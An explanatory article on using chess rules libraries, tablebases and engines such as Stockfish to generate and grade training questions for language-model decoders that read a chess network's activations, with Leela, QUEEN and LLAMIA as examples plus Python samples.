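# Game engines as automatic ground truth for decoders that put a game-playing network's activations into words

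## What the method is and why games suit it

An activation decoder is a language model trained to answer questions about the inside of another neural network. It takes a question in ordinary words and the network's activations, which are the numbers the network computes between its input and its output, and it answers in ordinary words. Most decoders so far read the activations of other language models. In 2026 researchers also built them for networks that play chess, where a computer program can write the training answers and grade the decoder's replies.

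In *Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) feed chess positions to the network of Leela Chess Zero (Leela), a leading open-source chess engine, and pass the network's activations to a language model with three billion parameters. They then ask the language model which pieces can check the black king. The question doesn't describe the board, so a correct reply has to come from the activations or from a lucky guess. If a white bishop on d3 can give check by moving to h7, for example, the correct reply names that bishop and that move. A program works out the answer from the rules and can check it against a machine-readable part of each reply, so no person has to decide what is correct. On held-out questions about how pieces move and interact in the current position, the decoder scored 98.97%.

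### The agent and its activations

In this example, the agent is Leela's network, the game-playing network whose activations the decoder reads. The full Leela engine combines the network with Monte Carlo tree search, a procedure that explores many continuations and spends more effort on the promising ones. The decoder reads the network alone, in one pass over one position. The network is a strong player even without search. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) reports that an earlier Leela network, without search, had a rating of over 2600 on the chess site Lichess, where the median grandmaster's blitz rating is 2730.

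Leela's network is a transformer, like a language model. A language model splits text into tokens and keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for each one, while Leela keeps a vector for each of the 64 squares. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026), a paper on fine-tuning the Leela network BT4, gives the sizes of the input and the layers. The input has 112 numbers per square, which encode the pieces in the current position and the seven before it, along with repetitions, castling rights, the side to move and the number of moves since the last capture or pawn move. Fifteen layers then update the vectors in turn, each mixing in information from other squares. Each layer produces 1,024 numbers per square. These numbers, called activations, total 65,536 per layer and just under a million for the whole pass.

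Two outputs come at the end. The policy gives a probability for each legal move. In the design of Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, the network computes one vector $q_i$ for each square $i$ as a starting point and another, $k_j$, for each square $j$ as a destination, and scores the move from $i$ to $j$ as

$$\ell_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}},$$

where $d$ is the length of the vectors. The resulting 64 × 64 table covers every move except promotions, which need separate handling. Dropping the illegal moves and normalising the rest yields the probabilities. The value, which is the other output, comes from averaging the final vectors over all squares and converting the average into chances of a win, a draw and a loss.

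*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) explains that both outputs are trained on self-play. The policy learns to match how often the tree search visited each move, and the value learns to predict how the games ended. Neither target includes labels for forks or pins, yet Monroe and colleagues found features inside their networks that correspond to both. The activations therefore hold chess content that is not explicit in the two outputs, and a decoder is supposed to put that content into words. This is also why one might read the activations instead of giving a language model a printout of the engine's top moves. In *Exploring Collaboration between a language and a non-language agent*, Harini, Singh and colleagues (2026) argue that such a printout discards most of the content.

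### From probes to decoders

The older tool for reading activations is the probe, a small classifier trained for one fixed question. Suppose $h$ is the activation vector for a square and the question is which piece stands there. A linear probe computes

$$\mathrm{softmax}(Wh + b),$$

a probability for each possible answer, and training on labelled positions sets the matrix $W$ and the vector $b$. A new question needs a new probe and new labels. Probes can pick up quite elaborate things all the same. Jenner and colleagues trained a slightly more complex one to name the best move two turns ahead, and it was right 92% of the time in positions where Leela finds a single best line.

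A decoder takes the question as part of its input. It estimates $p(a \mid h, q)$, the probability of answer $a$ given activations $h$ and question $q$, so one set of weights can handle many questions, including some that nobody thought of during training. But a language model can also use its general knowledge to produce a plausible answer that does not depend on $h$, which a linear probe is much less able to do.

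*LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, December 2024) introduced the approach. It defined the task of answering open-ended questions about a language model's activations and trained a decoder to do it. Earlier methods had inserted activations into a copy of the same model without training the copy to read them. The results were brittle because a model's early layers normally receive word embeddings, which look quite different from mid-network activations. Pan and colleagues trained the copy to interpret such activations.

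In their examples, the model under study receives an instruction, such as "Imagine you are a pirate", followed by an ordinary question, such as what colour the sky is. The decoder receives the resulting activations and a question about how the assistant will speak, and training raises the probability of the answer "Like a pirate". In the conference version of the paper, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2026) report that they often withhold the instruction's activations, because the decoder could otherwise copy the instruction's words from them. The later tokens' activations still contain information about the instruction because attention carries it forward. OpenAI's o1-preview wrote all 16,732 examples. On six tasks that involve recalling a fact about a named thing, such as a country's currency, the decoder beat linear probes by an average of 32.2 percentage points. The probe did better on one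 of the six, naming the position an athlete plays, by 75.9% to 65.2%.

A year later, in *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained decoders on a much larger and more varied mixture of about a million examples, or 65 million tokens. They kept the LatentQA questions about hidden instructions and added seven existing classification datasets, rewritten as yes-or-no questions such as whether a film review is positive. The remaining task needs no labels beyond the text itself. The decoder receives activations from one to twenty consecutive tokens and has to predict up to twenty tokens that came before or after them. The activations came from a quarter, a half and three quarters of the way through the network.

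The prompt to the decoder states the layer number, then has one placeholder for each activation vector, then the question. After the decoder's second layer, the software adds the borrowed vector $v_i$ to the decoder's own activation $h_i$ at each placeholder:

$$h_i' = h_i + \lVert h_i \rVert \, \frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i \rVert}.$$

The fraction keeps the direction of the borrowed vector and discards its length, and multiplying by $\lVert h_i \rVert$ gives it the length of the vector already in place. Without this step, vectors from different layers would have very different lengths, and each source would need its own tuning. The whole procedure takes little compute; for a model with eight billion parameters, it took ten hours on one H100 graphics processor.

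It also carried over to cases unlike the training data. One test used models fine-tuned to hint at a secret word without saying it. The decoder had never received activations from a fine-tuned model, but it named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that uses the model's internals.

### Where the right answers come from

Nobody knows the right answer to most questions about a language model's internal state. The LatentQA data give the pirate's goal as "To sail the Seven Seas", but o1-preview wrote that answer to fit the instruction, and nobody measured whether the activations contain such a goal. The conference abstract of *LatentQA* calls the data "pseudo-labeled", and Pan and colleagues concede that "we have no ground truth for latents", so the decoder may make things up. They reply that a decoder that only invented its answers could not do well on their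 reading tasks or steer the model's behaviour, as theirs does. That is a fair point about the questions they tested, but it gives little assurance about a new question with no answer to check against. A November 2026 review, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, still counts generalisation among the method's difficulties.

Poor answers harm training as well as testing. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) set out to reduce invented and vague replies. They suspect that many LatentQA answers are hard to recover from the activations, and that training on them therefore rewards guessing. When they replaced only that question set, the score on their own benchmark rose from 0.244 to 0.310, a larger gain than from any other single change they made. But a language model wrote the replacement answers too, this time from the written reasoning of the model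 under study.

Another option is to run an experiment on the network and use the result as the answer. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) did this in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*. They swapped one activation for another, or deleted part of the input, and trained a language model to predict how the output would change. Those answers were measured directly, but for the looser question of what kind of text makes a given internal feature active, they had to rely on descriptions from an automated procedure. The best trained model's descriptions predicted the feature's activity slightly better than the procedure's did (45.6 against 43.3, where 100 is a perfect correlation), which suggests that the descriptions used as the answer key were themselves only approximate.

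### What a chess program supplies

Chess removes this difficulty for a large class of questions, namely questions about the position. The position is fully specified, and a single line of text can record it. The usual format is Forsyth–Edwards Notation, or FEN. Here is one:

`r1bqkb1r/pppp1Qpp/2n2n2/4p3/2B1P3/8/PPPP1PPP/RNB1K1NR b KQkq - 0 4`

The part before the first space gives the eight rows of the board, starting from Black's side, with capitals for White's pieces, lowercase letters for Black's and digits for runs of empty squares. So `pppp1Qpp` means four black pawns, an empty square, a white queen and two more black pawns. The remaining fields give the side to move (`b` for Black), the castling rights, any square open to an en passant capture, and two move counters. A FEN leaves out the earlier positions that Leela's input has room for. Monroe and colleagues fill in missing history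 by repeating the earliest position they have.

A rules library is a program that represents positions and lists legal moves exactly but does not evaluate them. The most familiar one for Python is python-chess. An example in its documentation plays through a seven-move game that ends in the position above and tests for checkmate, and the library returns `True`. The library can also determine which pieces attack a square, which captures are possible and whether a king is in check. These answers take almost no computation, which allows training on a much larger scale. The schedule of Bhaskar and colleagues needs no human labelling and allows up to 240,000 steps of 256 examples each, or about 61 million examples if training does not stop early. Positions are also plentiful, since Lichess publishes its games and engines can play more.

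The library can also alter a position and immediately supply the new answer. Bhaskar and colleagues ask their decoder about the board as it would stand after a given sequence of one to eight moves. Jenner and colleagues add, remove or shift a piece and compare the network's computations on the two versions. If the decoder still reports a check from h7 after the bishop has left the board, a program can detect the error. The pirate example has no such test, because someone must judge the model's goal again whenever a few words of the instruction change.

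The rules alone don't give a way to calculate in reasonable time who stands better. That takes an analysis engine, a program that evaluates positions and moves by searching ahead through moves and replies. The standard choice is Stockfish. Such engines express an advantage in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn, but the unit no longer simply counts material. According to Stockfish's documentation, an advantage of 100 centipawns now means a 50% chance of winning against an equally strong opponent. Engines also return a principal variation (PV), the sequence of best moves they find for both sides. In one puzzle that Jenner and colleagues reproduce, the PV has three moves: White moves a knight to g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White mates with a rook on h4.

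An engine's evaluation is very strong evidence, but unlike a list of legal moves, it can be wrong. Stockfish discards more than 90% of the moves it could examine so that it can search deeply, and according to its documentation, this causes it to miss some short mates until late in the search.

### True of the board, true of the agent

All these programs can confirm facts about the board, but not whether the agent represents those facts. In the opening example, the rules establish that the bishop can give check on h7. But Leela's activations might encode only where the pieces are, and the decoder might work out the check from that. It would then give the same answer and get the same score as if Leela had represented the check.

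An engine's best line is an even less reliable label for the agent's plan when the agent misjudges the position. Jenner and colleagues kept only the puzzles that Leela solves, because there is no reason to expect the best line to be anywhere in Leela's activations when it fails a puzzle. If a decoder were trained to report Leela's plans with Stockfish's PV as the correct answer in every position, some of its labels would be good chess but false descriptions of what Leela plans. In the positions that Leela misjudges, the decoder would learn to describe a plan that may exist only in Stockfish.

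Some facts about the network are as easy to get as facts about the board. Running it shows which move it gives the highest probability and what chance of winning it assigns. But no chess engine, however strong, can determine what happens between input and output, such as whether the network represents a particular threat or which reply it expects, so these questions require experiments on the network itself.

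## Deciding what can settle each kind of question

Anyone who builds a question set for a chess decoder has to decide where each correct answer will come from. There are four places to get one: a rules library, a set of endgame tablebases, an analysis engine and the agent's own output. They cover different questions, and only some of their answers are exact. A small position helps to keep them apart:

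`6k1/5ppp/8/8/8/8/5PPP/4R1K1`

White has a king on g1, a rook on e1 and pawns on f2, g2 and h2. Black has a king on g8 and pawns on f7, g7 and h7. This line is only the first field of a FEN, so it doesn't show whose turn it is, which matters a lot here.

### Four sources of truth

With White to move, a rules library lists 20 legal moves: twelve by the rook, six by the pawns and two by the king. A program can play each one on a copy of the board and test for checkmate. Only rook to e8 (written Re8) gives checkmate. The rook attacks the king along the back row and covers f8 and h8, Black's own pawns fill the other squares next to the king, and no black piece can capture the rook or block it. In python-chess, `gives_check` tests whether a proposed move gives check, and `checkers` returns the squares of the pieces now giving check.

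The python-chess library gives exact answers if the question defines its terms and, for the few rules that depend on earlier moves, if the library has those moves. For example, a question about attacks must define whether a pinned piece still "attacks" a square on which it could not legally capture. Draws by repetition depend on earlier moves, because a player may claim a draw when the same position occurs for the third time. The library can detect this from the moves of the game, but a FEN alone doesn't contain enough information.

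An endgame tablebase stores the exact result, under perfect play, of every position with a small number of pieces. Programs build these tables backwards from checkmate. A position is won if some move leads to a position already known to be lost for the opponent, lost if every move leads to a win for the opponent, and drawn if neither ever becomes true. The widely used Syzygy tables cover up to seven pieces, including kings, so the rook position, which has nine, needs two captures before the tables cover it. An engine's search can sometimes find a forced way to reach a tablebase position. According to Stockfish's documentation, recent versions show a score of 200.00 pawns for a won tablebase position, and 199.50 means that the search has found a forced way to reach one in 25 moves. A tablebase win assumes perfect play, so a person or the agent might not manage to win from the same position.

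For most positions, answering questions about the best move or the better side requires an analysis engine. The engine searches one half-move ahead (a single move by one player), then two, then three, and this count is its depth. If it examined every possibility, depth 9 would be enough to find any mate in five, because the winner makes five moves and the loser four. But an exhaustive search is impractical beyond about depth 8 or 10. Stockfish searches far deeper by skipping most moves, though it follows some, such as checks, beyond the nominal depth. According to an estimate in its documentation, at depth 50 it considers about 1.5 moves per turn, out of the 20 to 40 that are usually legal. A label from a depth-18 search therefore does not guarantee that the engine examined every possibility within 18 half-moves.

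Some engine answers are much more reliable than others. For the question "does White have a forced mate in four?", a yes label is close to certain because a program can confirm the mate by playing out every defence with the rules library. A no label is less certain because the engine might have missed a mate.

Researchers mostly accept this risk. Cui, Ling and Ng (2026) concede in *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language* that engines are "not formally optimal", but treat their moves and evaluations as ground truth because they are accurate enough. Bhaskar and colleagues say that engine output "can be treated as oracle" if the engine searches for long enough. Trusting the engine seems fair when one move is far better than the rest, but much less convincing when two moves differ by a few centipawns, since another version of the engine or a longer search may reverse their order.

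The agent's own output settles questions about its behaviour. Besides the policy and value, the full Leela engine supplies the number of times its search visited each move, and a preferred line. If the network gave Re8 a probability of only 30%, that would be poor chess, but "30%" would still be the correct answer to a question about the agent's policy. The answer is exact only for a particular network and input, so the record should include the network file, the earlier positions supplied and, if there was a search, how long it ran. The value output likewise settles what the agent estimates, but it is only evidence about the position itself.

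### Which source for which question

The table applies these sources to the kinds of question people ask chess decoders. The examples use the rook position, with White to move unless the example mentions Black.

| Question type | Example | What settles it | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piece placement | What stands on e1? A white rook. | Rules library | Exact |
| Legal moves | How many does White have? 20. | Rules library | Exact |
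| Attackers | Which white piece attacks e8? The rook. | Rules library | Exact once "attack" has a definition |
| Checks | Which moves give check? Only Re8. | Rules library | Exact |
| Mate | Is Re8 mate? Yes. | Rules library; an engine for longer mates | Exact; longer mates are safe if found, uncertain if not |
| Threats | What does White threaten if it is Black's turn? Re8 mate. | Rules library for mate in one; otherwise an engine, after a pass | Exact for mate in one; otherwise approximate |
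| Best move | What should White play? Re8. | Rules library for mate in one; tablebase up to seven pieces; otherwise an engine | Exact in the first two cases; otherwise approximate, often with ties |
| Evaluation | Who stands better? White. | Tablebase or engine | Exact result from a tablebase; an engine's score varies with depth and version |
| PV | What is the best line? Re8, and the game is over. | Engine | Approximate, and often one of several |
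| Named tactical motifs | Is Re8 a back-rank mate? Yes. | A coded definition, sometimes with an engine | Only as good as the definition |
| The agent's choice | Which move gets the highest probability? | The agent's policy | Exact for that network and input |
| The agent's plans | If Black's pawn goes to h6, what will the agent aim for? | Its search output in part; otherwise experiments on the network | No engine can certify it |
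| Reasons | Why did White put the rook on e1? | The player's account, or experiments on the network | No engine can certify it |
| Human interest | Would a student learn from this position? | People | A matter of opinion |

### Threats

A threat is a move that would help the opponent if the side to move did nothing. The rules of chess don't allow a player to pass, but a program can make a null move, which hands over the turn without moving a piece. In the rook position with Black to move, the program passes for Black, lists White's 20 moves and finds that White is threatening Re8 mate.

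To find out which replies stop the threat, the program takes back the pass, plays each of Black's eight legal moves in turn and tries Re8 again after each one. Six are pawn moves, and each vacates a square the king can escape to. If the king moves to f8, it can capture the rook when it gives check on e8. Only the king's move to h8 fails, because Re8 is still mate. Seven of the eight moves therefore stop the threat, and the program can establish this with the rules library alone.

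To detect a threat to win a piece, for example, an analysis engine has to search the position after the pass. The program then compares the evaluations before and after the pass, and if White has gained more than a chosen cut-off, it records the first move of the engine's line as the threat. A free move is worth something in nearly every position, so a very low cut-off would count ordinary developing moves as threats.

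The method also does not work when the side to move is in check, because a pass would leave the king open to capture. It is misleading in zugzwang, where a player would be safe if they could pass but every legal move does damage. The search after the pass then finds no threat, although the player is about to lose.

### Best moves and principal variations

With White to move, the rook position has a single best move and a PV one move long. With Black to move, it is much less clear which answers should count as correct. Seven moves avoid the mate, but they all leave Black a rook down in a lost position. An engine will rank one of them first. An exact-match test would then mark a decoder wrong for naming any of the other six, even though its answer is no worse in any way that matters.

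Positions with several good moves are easy to find. Bhaskar and colleagues assembled 1,000 in which at least five moves had an expected win rate within 3% of the best move's. A PV makes the problem worse because the number of equally good lines multiplies with each tie. If each of four successive moves has two equally good options, there are 16 equally good lines, and the engine prints one. The MultiPV setting lets it print more, but Stockfish's documentation advises against this for anyone who wants the strongest move, since the extra lines use up search time. Tactical puzzles avoid most ties because only one sequence of moves leads to the advantage, but that also makes them atypical of chess positions.

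A PV also covers only one reply by the opponent at each turn. Cui and colleagues show the problem with noughts and crosses. A player who follows a fixed list of priorities (win if possible, then block, then take the centre, a corner or a side) draws against an opponent who starts in the centre but can lose to one who starts in a corner. To test whether a written chess strategy helps a player, they therefore try the engine's top three replies at each of the opponent's turns and continue with the one that the player handles worst. In a question set, the PV can settle "what line does the engine expect?", but "what should White do if Black plays something else?" needs a new search for each alternative.

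### Motifs, reasons and interest

Tactical motifs such as forks and pins are only partly facts about the board. Lichess' *Puzzle Themes* defines a fork as a move after which the moved piece attacks two opposing pieces at once. A rules library can test that directly, but the literal definition includes a queen that attacks two well-defended pawns, which few players would call a fork. A programmer can add conditions about the pieces' value and defenders, or ask an engine whether the move wins anything, but different programmers will add slightly different conditions. In the TalkChess thread *On Making a Puzzle Creation Algorithm*, one poster complains that hand-tuned code for picking good tactics "can easily go out of hand" and cites Lichess's puzzle script as an example. The themes in Lichess's puzzle data come from players' votes, as Cui and colleagues note, so a decoder may disagree with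 a label without being wrong about the board.

The rook position is an easy case. In a back-rank mate, a rook or queen gives checkmate along the king's home row, and the king's own pieces block its escape. A few lines of code can test each of these conditions.

Neither the rules library nor an engine can settle why White put the rook on e1. The rules library can show that the file is open and that the rook can mate on e8, and an engine can show whether the rook would have stood worse elsewhere. These checks establish only what the move achieves, and the position does not record where the rook came from. White may have had the mate in mind, wanted an open file on general principles, or been escaping an attack on another square.

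One can ask a human player why they played Re8. With the agent, one can go back to the position before the rook moved, put Black's pawn on h6 and run the network again. The king would then have an escape square on h7, so Re8 would no longer be mate. If the agent became less likely to move the rook from e1, that would be some evidence that the mate had influenced its choice, though not conclusive evidence, because the pawn on h6 changes other things as well.

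*Hallucinations on the Board* (Hebbar, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) presents ACT-Eval, a method for checking written chess commentary one statement at a time. Its factual score leaves out claims that are purely strategic or that its tools cannot verify. An engine cannot judge difficulty either. Lichess tells its users that Stockfish can assess whether their moves are sound but not how hard those moves are to find. Difficulty can instead be measured by recording how often players find the move. Deciding whether a position is interesting requires asking people, who may well disagree.

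### From centipawns to winning chances

If several moves are acceptable, it makes sense to mark an answer by how much it gives away compared with the best move. Centipawns are a bad unit for this because the same loss can matter a great deal in one position and hardly at all in another. Lichess converts them into a winning chance:

$$\text{Win\%} = 50 + 50\left(\frac{2}{1+\exp(-0.00368208\,c)} - 1\right),$$

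where $c$ is the evaluation in centipawns from the point of view of the player in question. The curve is steep in the middle and flat at both ends. A player who loses 100 centipawns from a level position goes from 50% to 40.9%, a drop of about 9 points. A player who loses 100 centipawns from +800 goes from 95.0% to 92.9%, a drop of about 2.

The win-probability loss of a move is then the Win% after the engine's best move minus the Win% after the move played. This loss is zero for the best move and zero or more for every other move, so no move can count as a gain. This is why Lichess tells its users that, to an engine, "good moves don't exist".

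A question about White's winning chances has no definite answer until it specifies whose games it is about. Lichess converts engine scores to winning chances with a formula fitted to games between players rated around 2300, so the formula describes what happens when strong humans play on from a position. Stockfish's own scale describes games between two copies of Stockfish, and a one-pawn advantage on that scale means a 50% chance of winning. Practically all the other games are draws, according to a poster in the TalkChess thread *New Stockfish 15,1 evaluations*, so the side with the advantage collects about 75% of the points, counting each draw as half a point. Lichess's formula gives 59% for the same score. The agent's value output is a third estimate, learned from its own games.

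### Where a mistake begins

Websites and researchers, not Stockfish, label moves as mistakes or blunders, and they use different cut-offs. Hebbar and colleagues call a move good if it loses at most 10 points of Win%, an inaccuracy from 10 to 20, a mistake from 20 to 30 and a blunder above 30. Bhaskar and colleagues, whose chess-explaining model is called QUEEN, call any move a mistake if it lowers the expected win rate by 10% or more.

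Hebbar and colleagues present their bands as the ones Lichess uses, but Lichess's bands are half as wide. The mistake is easy to make because Lichess's source code, which a user quotes in the forum thread *What is the difference between blunders, mistakes and inaccuracies in chess mean?*, does contain the cut-offs 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. But the code applies them to the part of the formula inside the large brackets, which runs from −1 to +1. The formula multiplies that part by 50, so a drop of 0.1 is 5 points of Win%, and the true cut-offs are 5, 10 and 15. (The quoted code has an older constant, 0.004, but this does not affect the conversion.) Another thread, *What Constitutes an Inaccuracy?*, quotes newer code with the same three numbers, and a poster there also reads them as 10%, 20% and 30%.

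Labels from actual games confirm the narrower bands. A user in *Relative Accuracy in Chess Insights* calculated the Win% lost by moves that Lichess had labelled. An inaccuracy lost 5.7 points, a mistake 13 and a blunder 17. A blog post on Lichess, *Blunders, mistakes, and inaccuracies*, describes a move by Black that raised White's advantage from 2.3 to 4.6 pawns. Lichess called it a mistake. By the formula, the move lost 14.5 points, which the wider bands would class as an inaccuracy.

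| Points of Win% lost | Hebbar and colleagues | Lichess's code | Bhaskar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 10 | Good | Inaccuracy | Not a mistake |
| 10 to 15 | Inaccuracy | Mistake | Mistake |
| 15 to 20 | Inaccuracy | Blunder | Mistake |
| 20 to 30 | Mistake | Blunder | Mistake |
| Over 30 | Blunder | Blunder | Mistake |

The last column assumes that the expected win rate in QUEEN's definition behaves like Lichess's Win%. If it does, QUEEN's threshold for a mistake is the same as Lichess's.

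The difference affects what ACT-Eval measures. When Hebbar and colleagues test whether a commentary recognises bad moves, they leave out the 60 of their 325 positions in which the move lost between 10 and 20 points because, they say, human annotators routinely disagree with the engine in that range, often for sound practical reasons. Leaving a gap between clearly good and clearly bad moves is sensible and works wherever the gap lies. But by Lichess's standard, all 60 moves were mistakes or blunders, and some of the moves that count as good were inaccuracies. A score on this test therefore reflects how well a commentary recognises fairly drastic errors.

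Forced mates need separate rules because a mate has no centipawn value, and a shallow search can miss one and produce a plainly false label. A poster in *What Constitutes an Inaccuracy?* gives an example in which White had a forced mate in seven, but Lichess scored the position after White's correct move at only +8.6, probably because it had not searched deeply enough. If Black had then played the best reply, the next search would have found the mate, and Lichess would have falsely labelled Black's move as the one that allowed it.

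The engine's version also matters. On 1 September 2026, Stockfish's developers updated the model that sets its centipawn scale. According to the commit message, which appears in NCM's *Dev Builds » 20260901-1504* (2026), a score previously shown as 78 is now shown as roughly 100, and only the displayed numbers change. Suppose a move from a level position lost 90 centipawns on the old scale, or 8.2 points of Win%. On the new scale it loses about 115 centipawns, or 10.4 points. With a cut-off at 10 points, the update alone turns this move into a mistake.

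Published results already mix scales in this way. ACT-Eval uses Stockfish 14.1 at depth 18, and Cui and colleagues use Stockfish 16. The developers tied centipawns to winning chances between those two versions, but both studies apply Lichess's formula, so their percentages are not strictly comparable. If a dataset stores the raw evaluation, engine version, depth, formula and cut-off with each label, later users can at least recompute the label.

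### Other games

In Go, too, some questions can be settled exactly and others need judgement, but fewer can be settled exactly. A program can list legal moves and captures without error, but it has to know which rule set is in use, because rule sets differ on repeated positions and scoring. Under Japanese rules, the players have to agree at the end on which stones are dead, so even the final score can depend on judgement. Go also has no equivalent of the endgame tablebase, because the board fills up as the game goes on.

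That leaves strong engines such as KataGo for most questions of interest, and their errors can be large. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent that regularly beat KataGo by luring it into building a ring-shaped group of stones and then capturing the whole group. In such positions, KataGo's evaluation would have been a confident but badly wrong label.

In games with hidden information, the simulator can answer some factual questions that the agent cannot. In Kuhn poker, a toy game with a jack, a queen and a king, each player puts one chip in the pot and receives one card. Suppose the agent holds the queen and the opponent bets another chip. The simulator can report the opponent's card, but the agent cannot know it. If the card is a jack and the training label is "jack", the decoder is rewarded for a lucky guess, because the agent's input doesn't reveal the card.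 A fairer question would ask how likely the agent should think a king is, but the answer depends on the opponent's strategy as well as the rules. The probability is 75% if the opponent always bets with a king and one time in three with a jack, and 100% if the opponent never bluffs.

The best move also depends on the opponent. Against the opponent who bluffs one time in three, calling the bet wins three chips a quarter of the time and loses one chip otherwise, so on average it gains nothing over folding. Against someone who bluffs more often, the agent should call. Researchers therefore usually assess a whole strategy by its exploitability, which is how badly it does against the opponent best suited to beat it. In an example from Cui and colleagues, a rock-paper-scissors player who always chooses rock breaks even against a random opponent, as a perfect player would, but loses every round to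 one who chooses paper. A program can compute exploitability exactly in a game as small as Kuhn poker but can only estimate it in large games.

In a video game, a researcher can save the state, try a different action and see what happens. *Learning Explicit Behavioral Models with Adaptive Questions and World-Model Probes* (Shindo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) uses this to generate and mark questions about three Atari-style games. The player it examines is a set of explicit rules and predictions, not a neural network, but the marking would work for either. The researchers save a state and run a short series of actions in the real game. The player's own model then predicts the outcome of the same actions, and a program compares the prediction with the real outcome for events, score, lives and the movement of objects.

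An answer to a written question can enter the answer key if it rests on a logged event, a run from a saved state or a deliberate change to the game. Shindo and colleagues also allow answers that rest on an entry already accepted into the player's model of how the game works. This is weaker evidence, because such an entry is a learned hypothesis and may be wrong in a way nobody has tested yet.

A researcher can find out what would have happened if the player had jumped a moment earlier by loading a saved state and replaying the game with that change. Finding the best action is much harder, because few video games have anything like Stockfish, and the final score shows only how well one way of playing turned out. If the game involves chance, a single run shows one possible outcome, so the researcher has to repeat it with different random seeds and report how often each result occurs.

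## Making the question set

Once each type of question has a reliable source of answers, a program can write training questions by the million. It works in this order:

1. Sample a position, usually from a database of games, and store the game's identifier with it.
2. Choose a question type and one of its templates, then fill the blanks with a square, a piece or a sequence of moves.
3. Compute the answer, in most cases with the rules library.
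4. Write the answer twice, once as a sentence for the decoder to learn and once as a list or code that another program can compare with the decoder's reply.
5. Remove duplicates.
6. Split the questions into training, validation and test sets, keeping all questions from one game together.

The last two steps take very little code, but a mistake in either can inflate every score that anyone later reports.

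### QUEEN's question catalogue

For the first training phase of QUEEN, Bhaskar and colleagues took positions from Lichess's public games and wrote thirteen types of question. Seven are static and ask where the pieces stand. The other six are dynamic and ask how the pieces can move and interact. QUEEN's notation calls the players the mover (the player whose turn it is) and the opponent instead of White and Black.

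| Group | Question type | Sample question and answer, or form of answer |
|---|---|---|
| Static | Piece on a square | What is on d4? The mover's knight. |
| Static | Squares that hold a piece | Where are the mover's rooks? On a1 and h1. |
| Static | Pieces on a file | What is on the e-file? One of the mover's pawns and the opponent's king. |
| Static | Pieces on a rank | A list, going along the rank |
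| Static | Pieces on a diagonal | A list, or "open diagonal" |
| Static | Piece counts | Mover: 5 pawns, 2 knights and so on, then the same for the opponent |
| Static | Material | How many points has each side? Mover 39, opponent 34. |
| Dynamic | Legal moves of a piece | Where can the mover's knight on d4 go? c6 and e6. |
| Dynamic | Attackers and defenders | Pieces that attack the pawn on d3, then pieces that defend it |
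| Dynamic | Captures | Every capture the mover can make |
| Dynamic | Checks | Every check the mover can give |
| Dynamic | Ways out of check | Captures, blocks and king moves |
| Dynamic | Checkmate | Is it checkmate? Yes, the mover's king on b1 is mated. |

Each question is about either the current position or a future one, reached by one to eight moves listed in the question. Together with the split between static and dynamic questions, this gives four groups: static current, dynamic current, static future and dynamic future. One static future question asks which pieces stand on the fourth rank after White's bishop moves to h4. The answer is the pawn on d4 and the bishop on h4. Leela still processes only the current position, so the decoder has to work out the effect of the moves.

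Each type has three phrasings for the question and answer. The decoder also gets 76 new tokens, one for each of the 64 squares and one for each of the 12 kinds of piece (six for the mover and six for the opponent). Bhaskar and colleagues added these tokens because the language model does not split square names into tokens consistently, and because words such as "bishop" and "knight" have meanings outside chess that could interfere with the new task.

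Training goes through the four groups in order, and each stage after the first repeats some earlier material so that the decoder doesn't forget it. The first stage uses only static current questions. The second is 90% dynamic current and 10% static current. The third is 86% static future, 8% dynamic current and 6% static current, and the last is 80% dynamic future, 8% static future and 6% each of the two current groups. If every stage runs to its planned length, a third of all examples are dynamic future questions and 14% are static future ones. On held-out questions, QUEEN's accuracy was above 96% in all four groups.

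### Two questions in code

The following Python functions use python-chess to make a legal-move question and a future-position question. Each returns the question, the answer as a sentence and the answer in a form that a program can check.

```python
def legal_move_question(board, rng):
    own = [s for s, p in board.piece_map().items() if p.color == board.turn]
    start = rng.choice(own)
    answer = sorted({chess.square_name(m.to_square)
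                     for m in board.legal_moves if m.from_square == start})
    question = f"Where can the piece on {chess.square_name(start)} move?"
    sentence = "It can move to " + ", ".join(answer) if answer else "It cannot move"
    return question, sentence + ".", answer

def future_position_question(board, next_moves, rng):
    line = next_moves[:rng.randint(1, 8)]
    after = board.copy()
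    for move in line:
        after.push(move)
    square = rng.choice(chess.SQUARES)
    piece = after.piece_at(square)
    moves = " ".join(m.uci() for m in line)
    question = f"After {moves}, what is on {chess.square_name(square)}?"
    if piece is None:
        return question, "The square is empty.", "empty"
    colour = "white" if piece.color else "black"
    sentence = f"There is a {colour} {chess.piece_name(piece.piece_type)}."
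    return question, sentence, piece.symbol()
```

Here `next_moves` holds the moves that followed in the actual game. In the rook position from the previous section, if White is to move and the program picks e1, the first function returns twelve squares.

A designer also has to decide how to mark a partly correct list. Suppose the true answer is c6 and e6, and the decoder names c6, e6 and f5. An exact-match rule gives no credit. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu, 2026) scores lists of legal moves by intersection over union, which divides the number of squares in both lists by the number in either. The same reply would score 2/3. Partial credit is more informative early in training, but it also rewards guesses. A decoder that has recovered only the knight's position, d4, could list all eight squares a knight can reach from there on an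 empty board and score 2/8.

### LLAMIA's simpler data

Harini and colleagues used a much simpler set for the first training stage of their chess-reading model, LLAMIA. According to their appendix, they sampled five million positions from Lichess's evaluation database, spread evenly over openings, middlegames and endgames, and used only games between players rated 1200 or higher. According to the main text, however, the data came from the agent's self-play. They ran Leela's BT4 network once on each position and recorded its activations, policy and value. The training data pair each position with Leela's top moves and evaluations.

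The questions use four fixed templates, which ask for an evaluation with a continuation, a principal variation, a list of legal moves, or a short description. Leela's top move is a fact about the agent as well as the board, unlike the answers to QUEEN's first-phase questions. But a decoder trained to report that move could learn to reproduce the policy without learning to report anything else.

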